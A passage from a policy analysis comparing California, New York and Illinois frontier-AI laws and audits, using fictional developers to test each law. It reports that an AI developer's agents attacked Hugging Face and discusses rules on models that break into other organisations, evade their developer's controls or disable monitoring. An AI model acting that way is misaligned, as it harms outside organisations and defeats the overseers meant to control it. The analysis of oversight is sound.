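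The first version of the bill would have given developers far more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified the model, and the hospital would have had to overcome that presumption. In return, the private body would have had to present a plan ensuring that certified models carried an acceptable level of risk, and withdraw certificates from models that failed its requirements. Certification would have been a judgement of adequacy, but the body making it would have earned fees from the companies it certified.

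According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2026 version of the bill replaced certification with two kinds of audit. One would have tested compliance with state law, and the other would have measured a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law contains no such standard. The agency must consult on identifying standards, but its list of duties covers selecting auditors, so it is unclear what standard an audit would have to follow to be relevant in court.

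AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework seems to fit this definition.

Registered auditors must give the audited company a signed report. They may not take on an audit if a financial or personal tie would impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred such jobs for 12 months after the audit, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

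Illinois has therefore created demand for auditors but has no state system for approving them. California is building such a system without creating demand for audits. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a first step.

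Money could still compromise the audits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the California State Senate's website. Few nonprofits could pay such a bill, and neither Illinois nor California provides public money for audits. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests would let an auditor accept free credits. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

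### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add two duties to SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The first duty would be to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was referring to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The second duty would be to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that the model cannot get around the company's internal controls.

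These would be the first safeguards that SB 53 itself prescribes. A large developer must now describe how it manages risks from in-house use, but it could comply with the law by describing very little monitoring.

OpenAI's definition covers the Hugging Face attack but is otherwise narrow. It would exclude an agent that took over a stranger's servers to gain computing power without touching confidential data. It would also exclude one that disabled its own developer's monitoring and attacked nobody else, although the cybersecurity duty might help to prevent that.

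The state would also learn little from monitoring unless developers had to report what they found. SB 53's injury requirements would still exclude most escapes. Arnold and Llerena propose going further by giving state agencies investigative powers and letting them share what they learn about models in internal use. They also suggest that third-party auditors could gather facts after an incident, which an annual compliance audit is poorly designed to do.

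### Whether such rules protect the largest companies

Critics suspected OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that extra staff, technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

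The business journalist Pranav Dixit offered another cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

Kimura conceded that the new protections might be necessary even if his objection is right. SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds also weaken his objection, because they spare small companies. If legislators applied the monitoring duty to every frontier developer, well-funded newcomers with little revenue would have the most to fear. Exempting them would protect competition but leave some very capable models unmonitored.

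A company that sincerely wanted safer testing would have the same reason as a cynical one to want its competitors bound by the rule, since otherwise it would bear the burden alone. A Google DeepMind employee made this point to Dixit by asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" OpenAI's motives are therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

OpenAI's record gives reason to check what it supports when a bill is close to passing. Nathan Calvin welcomed the request but called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of those now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

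OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, too late for much debate. The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November go well beyond the two duties OpenAI requested. Their baseline safety standards would provide an outside measure of whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which the Illinois audit lacks. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

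### The federal threat to state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. The federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can forbid them to go further. In 2025 Congress considered including a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but dropped the idea.

President Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 53, for example, violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. It might argue that one state was regulating a national market, or that forcing companies to publish safety plans violated their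 freedom of speech.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws. Its position became less consistent in April, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, officials briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. In June they settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access.

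Some federal proposals would preserve or extend the states' approach. Two legislators from different parties have circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act would limit new state duties but may still leave states some authority, since one of its sponsors published an outline in November that would let more protective state laws survive.

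OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that then become the basis for a national standard. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants that standard to include mandatory safety rules and a way to pause development. He expected an opportunity in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives.

Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. The state's emergency management agency designates the federal rules that qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal audits would have to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit clause does not expressly mention either. These conditions apply only when Illinois chooses to accept a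 federal substitute, so they would not protect the state's law from pre-emption by Congress.

As December 2026 approached, Congress had not passed a law to replace the states' laws, and the main federal proposals still differed on whether states could require more than the federal government does.

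## One model under seven legal texts: what each would demand

SB 1047, the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 would all cover a large enough model from a rich enough company, but they would apply very different rules to its release, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company called Alder has annual revenue of $2 billion. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $200 million. Alder's tests cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. When testers try to get that help, Alder's safeguards stop 96 of 100 attempts. Alder wants to sell access to the model.

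We assume that each text is fully in force. To show what would happen if Alder misjudged the danger, we also assume that a customer later uses the model in a biological attack that kills 60 people.

### The three texts that could have stopped the release

Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, Alder could not have made a positive safety determination unless a stronger model already had one. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol and a yearly certificate, both for the Frontier Model Division, not the public.

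The protocol would have been hard to write honestly, because Alder's tests do not support a "reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability. The four failures in 100 also weaken any assurance that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Release would have been lawful only if no unreasonable risk remained.

After the attack, a court could have fined Alder at least $20 million, a tenth of its computing costs, if it found that the risk had been unreasonable. The bill's protection for good-faith errors would not have helped Alder, because it covered mistaken determinations and Alder never made one. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

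SB 1047 as passed would have given more people access to Alder's safety documents. Alder would have published a redacted protocol, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. An independent auditor would have read the underlying records. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer would have sent the attorney general a signed statement describing the risk, how the officer had checked compliance, and what materials they had reviewed.

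Release would again have depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. Alder would not have been liable merely because its judgement proved wrong, since its duty was to take reasonable care. If it had been careless, a court could have fined it up to $20 million because of the deaths, and the attorney general could also have sought damages. The court could have imposed the fine without deciding whether 60 deaths amounted to "mass casualties", a term the bill never defined.

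The RAISE bill of June 2025 would have required a published protocol, a fuller copy for state officials on request, and detailed test records. It did not require an audit, although Cooley describes the original law as requiring one. The bill would have barred Alder from releasing the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

An attack that killed 60 people might not have met that bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it would still have been evidence that the risk of a larger attack was unreasonable. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation, and could have sued before anyone was hurt.

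Nobody could have told Alder in advance whether its release was lawful under any of these three texts. The danger depends on how many attempts a person can make, as well as on the figure of 96 in 100. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, a person who tries 50 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.96^50). If Alder closes accounts after five attempts and people cannot open new ones, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. The danger also depends on how much the model's answers would help, which Alder's tests did not establish.

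### The four texts that leave the decision to Alder

Under SB 53, Alder must publish its framework and, when it releases the model, a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment. It must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models in-house. Alder may report that it could not rule out the model helping someone make biological weapons and release it the same day, unless its own framework forbids the release.

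After the attack, Alder would have 15 days to report it to Cal OES. Its mistaken judgement would not itself violate SB 53. The state could seek a fine if Alder had departed from its framework, left required results out of its report or misled the public. Alder might have misled the public by claiming that its filters "prevent" misuse, but not by accurately describing the four failures. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of Alder's revenue. A $20 million fine under SB 1047 would have been 1 per cent of its revenue.

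If the attack had killed ten people and done little other harm, Alder would probably not have had to report it. The harm would be below the law's threshold, and a customer's misuse of a working model is not a loss of control. The same would be true in New York and Illinois.

The amended RAISE Act requires the same two documents. Alder must also register with DIGIT, New York's oversight office, and report the attack within 72 hours. Release is lawful if Alder has registered and paid its share of the office's costs. Alder could face fines for the same failures as in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations. DIGIT could perhaps adopt a rule requiring Alder to submit its reasons for the release, but nobody has tested that power.

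Illinois SB 315 has the same fines and 72-hour deadline as New York's law and also leaves the release decision to Alder. The Illinois General Assembly also required summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. From 2028, Alder would also need an auditor, who could read the unredacted documents.

The Illinois audit clause closely follows the one in SB 1047. Both call for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". In SB 1047, that section contained the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so an auditor would have had to consider whether Alder's safeguards were good enough. The Illinois section contains neither rule, so its audit is narrower.

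OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would not affect Alder's release. The two new duties concern models that break into other organisations or get around their developer's controls, not customers who want a weapon. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's global affairs team set out the proposals in a LinkedIn post, and no statutory wording seems to exist yet. The proposals would keep the law's reliance on disclosure, and OpenAI called SB 53 "an important foundation for frontier AI safety in California" in a statement quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*.

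*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Alder would face fairly few differences between them, since it could use the same framework and transparency report in all three states. It would mainly have to track different deadlines, two registrations and one audit.

### The five questions answered

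The table applies to Alder's planned release. "Unclear" marks answers that depend on disputed or missing wording.

| Text | Must Alder publish its plan? | Must it follow the plan? | Must the plan be adequate by an outside standard? | Must Alder conclude that the model is safe enough? | Does anyone independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | No, the state receives it | Yes | Yes, "reasonable assurance" | Yes | Unclear: audits "as appropriate" |
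| SB 1047 as passed | Yes | Yes | Yes, reasonable care | Yes | Yes, every year |
| RAISE bill, June 2025 | Yes | Unclear: Alder must put the plan into effect | Yes, must "appropriately reduce" risk | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amended RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No; unclear whether DIGIT could add a standard | No; unclear whether DIGIT could require reasons | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, for compliance only |
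| SB 53 with OpenAI's amendments | Yes | Yes | Unclear: two required safeguards, no stated level | No | No |

None of the seven texts would require Alder to publish a full argument that the model is safe enough to release. SB 1047 as passed would have required Alder to reach a view about the risk and defend it if challenged, but the signed statement would have gone to the attorney general, not the public.

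### A weak plan kept and a strong plan broken

Now suppose that Alder's framework is thin, covering all ten required subjects in a few pages. For biological weapons, Alder promises 40 hours of testing by its own staff, a filter on the model's answers, and approval by the head of product. Alder does all of this and reports the results accurately.

Alder then complies with SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. An Illinois auditor should give it a favourable report. OpenAI's amendments would require better monitoring and cybersecurity, but not a better test for biological weapons.

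Alder would have fared worse under the older texts. Its protocol would probably have failed the March 2024 requirement of reasonable assurance. Under the June 2025 RAISE bill, it might not have counted as a protocol, and Alder could have faced a fine. Under SB 1047 as passed, a court would have weighed the quality of Alder's plan and compared the plan with those of its rivals. The state could not have fined Alder before any harm or imminent threat, but it could have asked a court to stop the release.

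Both versions of SB 1047 also required a protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. Alder's promise of 40 hours would easily pass that test because it is precise, even if it is weak. The test would have ruled out vague promises, which SB 53 allows.

Birch, another fictional company, has the same revenue as Alder and an equally capable model. Its framework promises 400 hours of testing by outside biologists before any release. Some of the biologists leave the project early. Birch releases the model after 340 hours and reports the shortfall truthfully.

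Birch has done more than eight times as much testing as Alder, with better qualified people, but it has broken its framework. Under SB 53 the attorney general could seek a fine against Birch but would have no case against Alder. Birch's honesty would protect it from a charge of misleading the public, but not from the separate penalty for breaking its framework.

In Illinois, the auditor must report whether Birch has "substantially complied" and describe any "material" deviations. The auditor might reasonably decide that 340 hours was close enough. But in an earlier print of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the word "substantially". On a literal reading, Birch could receive a favourable audit and still owe a fine.

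Birch would also have violated SB 1047 as passed, which required a developer to ensure that staff implemented its protocol "as written". But the state could not have fined Birch for the missing 60 hours unless the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. In judging whether Birch had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered both the strength of its plan and how faithfully it had followed it, and would probably have viewed Birch more favorably than Alder. It is less clear whether Birch would have violated the June 2025 RAISE bill, which required a developer to implement its protocol but didn't make clear whether every missed detail was a violation.

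There are good reasons to penalise Birch. Customers and officials may have relied on its promise, and a company that could ignore its framework without penalty could advertise 400 hours and perform 40. Birch could also have changed its framework instead of breaking it. Any fine might be small, and the attorney general might not sue.

None of this makes Alder's model safer. Some customers may avoid a company that promises so little, but someone seeking help with a weapon would not avoid it for that reason.

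### The model that stays inside the company

Suppose next that Alder never sells the model and uses it only to write software and do research. The main dangers are now that an employee misuses the model or someone steals its weights.

In the March 2024 text of SB 1047, the duties on security, shutdown and the protocol applied before training, so they would have covered Alder whatever it did with the finished model. The later bar applied to "commercial, public, or widespread use", and it is unclear whether use by a few thousand employees would have counted as widespread.

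SB 1047 as passed was clearer, since its ban covered ordinary in-house use. Alder would have had to send the attorney general a statement within 30 days of starting that use. It might never have had to send another, because the clause on yearly statements applied only while a model remained in commercial or public use. The yearly audit requirement had no such condition. The June 2025 RAISE bill had a similar ban.

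Under SB 53, Alder may use the model no matter how dangerous it is, as long as Alder follows its own framework. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model to anyone outside the company. The public can read how Alder says it manages in-house risk in general, but may never learn that this model exists. Cal OES would receive a summary of any assessment Alder made.

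New York would learn slightly more, because DIGIT has more say over when Alder sends its summaries, and Alder would have to register even though it had no customers for the model. Illinois has similar rules but requires developers to renew their registration every year rather than every two. More importantly, Illinois has the only enacted law that would require an independent auditor to go into the company and check whether Alder had kept its promises about in-house use.

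OpenAI's amendments would matter most here because they concern how a model behaves inside the company. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the duty to monitor training and evaluation would continue once staff began using the model for everyday work. The amendments would not clearly stop an employee from asking the model for help with a pathogen.

### Judging a plan without agreed standards

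A law could address Alder's thin framework by requiring an adequate one, but opponents of SB 1047 argued that nobody knew how to define "adequate". Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Sherman's objection is strong when a case is close. There is no accepted rule for whether safeguards must stop 96, 99 or 99.9 per cent of attacks, or for how skilled the attackers should be. A supporter of SB 1047, in an opinion article that IAPP quoted, asked why the law should treat AI differently from medicines, aircraft and food. One difference is that regulators in those industries can use long-established tests, while AI developers still disagree about how to measure how much a model helps a novice.

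Hiring an auditor does not solve this problem. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide an auditor in collecting evidence and avoiding conflicts of interest, but not in deciding how many attacks a filter should stop.

SB 1047 offered a partial answer. The March 2024 version required a developer without a determination to implement the available guidance. The final version required developers only to consider it, along with industry best practices, and left courts to decide whether they had taken reasonable care. Courts often judge new technologies this way, without waiting for a detailed standard. But Alder would have learned whether its safeguards were good enough only after it had released the model or the state had sued. That uncertainty might have led a cautious company to withhold a useful model needlessly, or a reckless one to release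 a model in the hope of never being sued.

The lack of standards makes good plans hard to rank, but a judge could still recognise a very poor one. The judge could see that 40 hours of testing by Alder's own staff is too little when its competitors hire biologists for hundreds of hours, without having to choose between 96 and 99 per cent. A law could set a minimum, which might include tests with the safeguards removed, some outside testers, and an estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve. Companies might do no more than the minimum, and legislators would have to update it, but it would exclude plans like Alder's.

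Technical uncertainty is only one reason the enacted laws lack such a minimum. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. A law modelled on what leading companies already do is easier to pass, and it requires little of companies that do less.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let Alder decide whether to release a model whose safeguards failed four times in 100, but would have required it to publish its reasons if it did. Alder could still have released the model with a poor explanation, but outside experts could have challenged its reasoning before an attack occurred.
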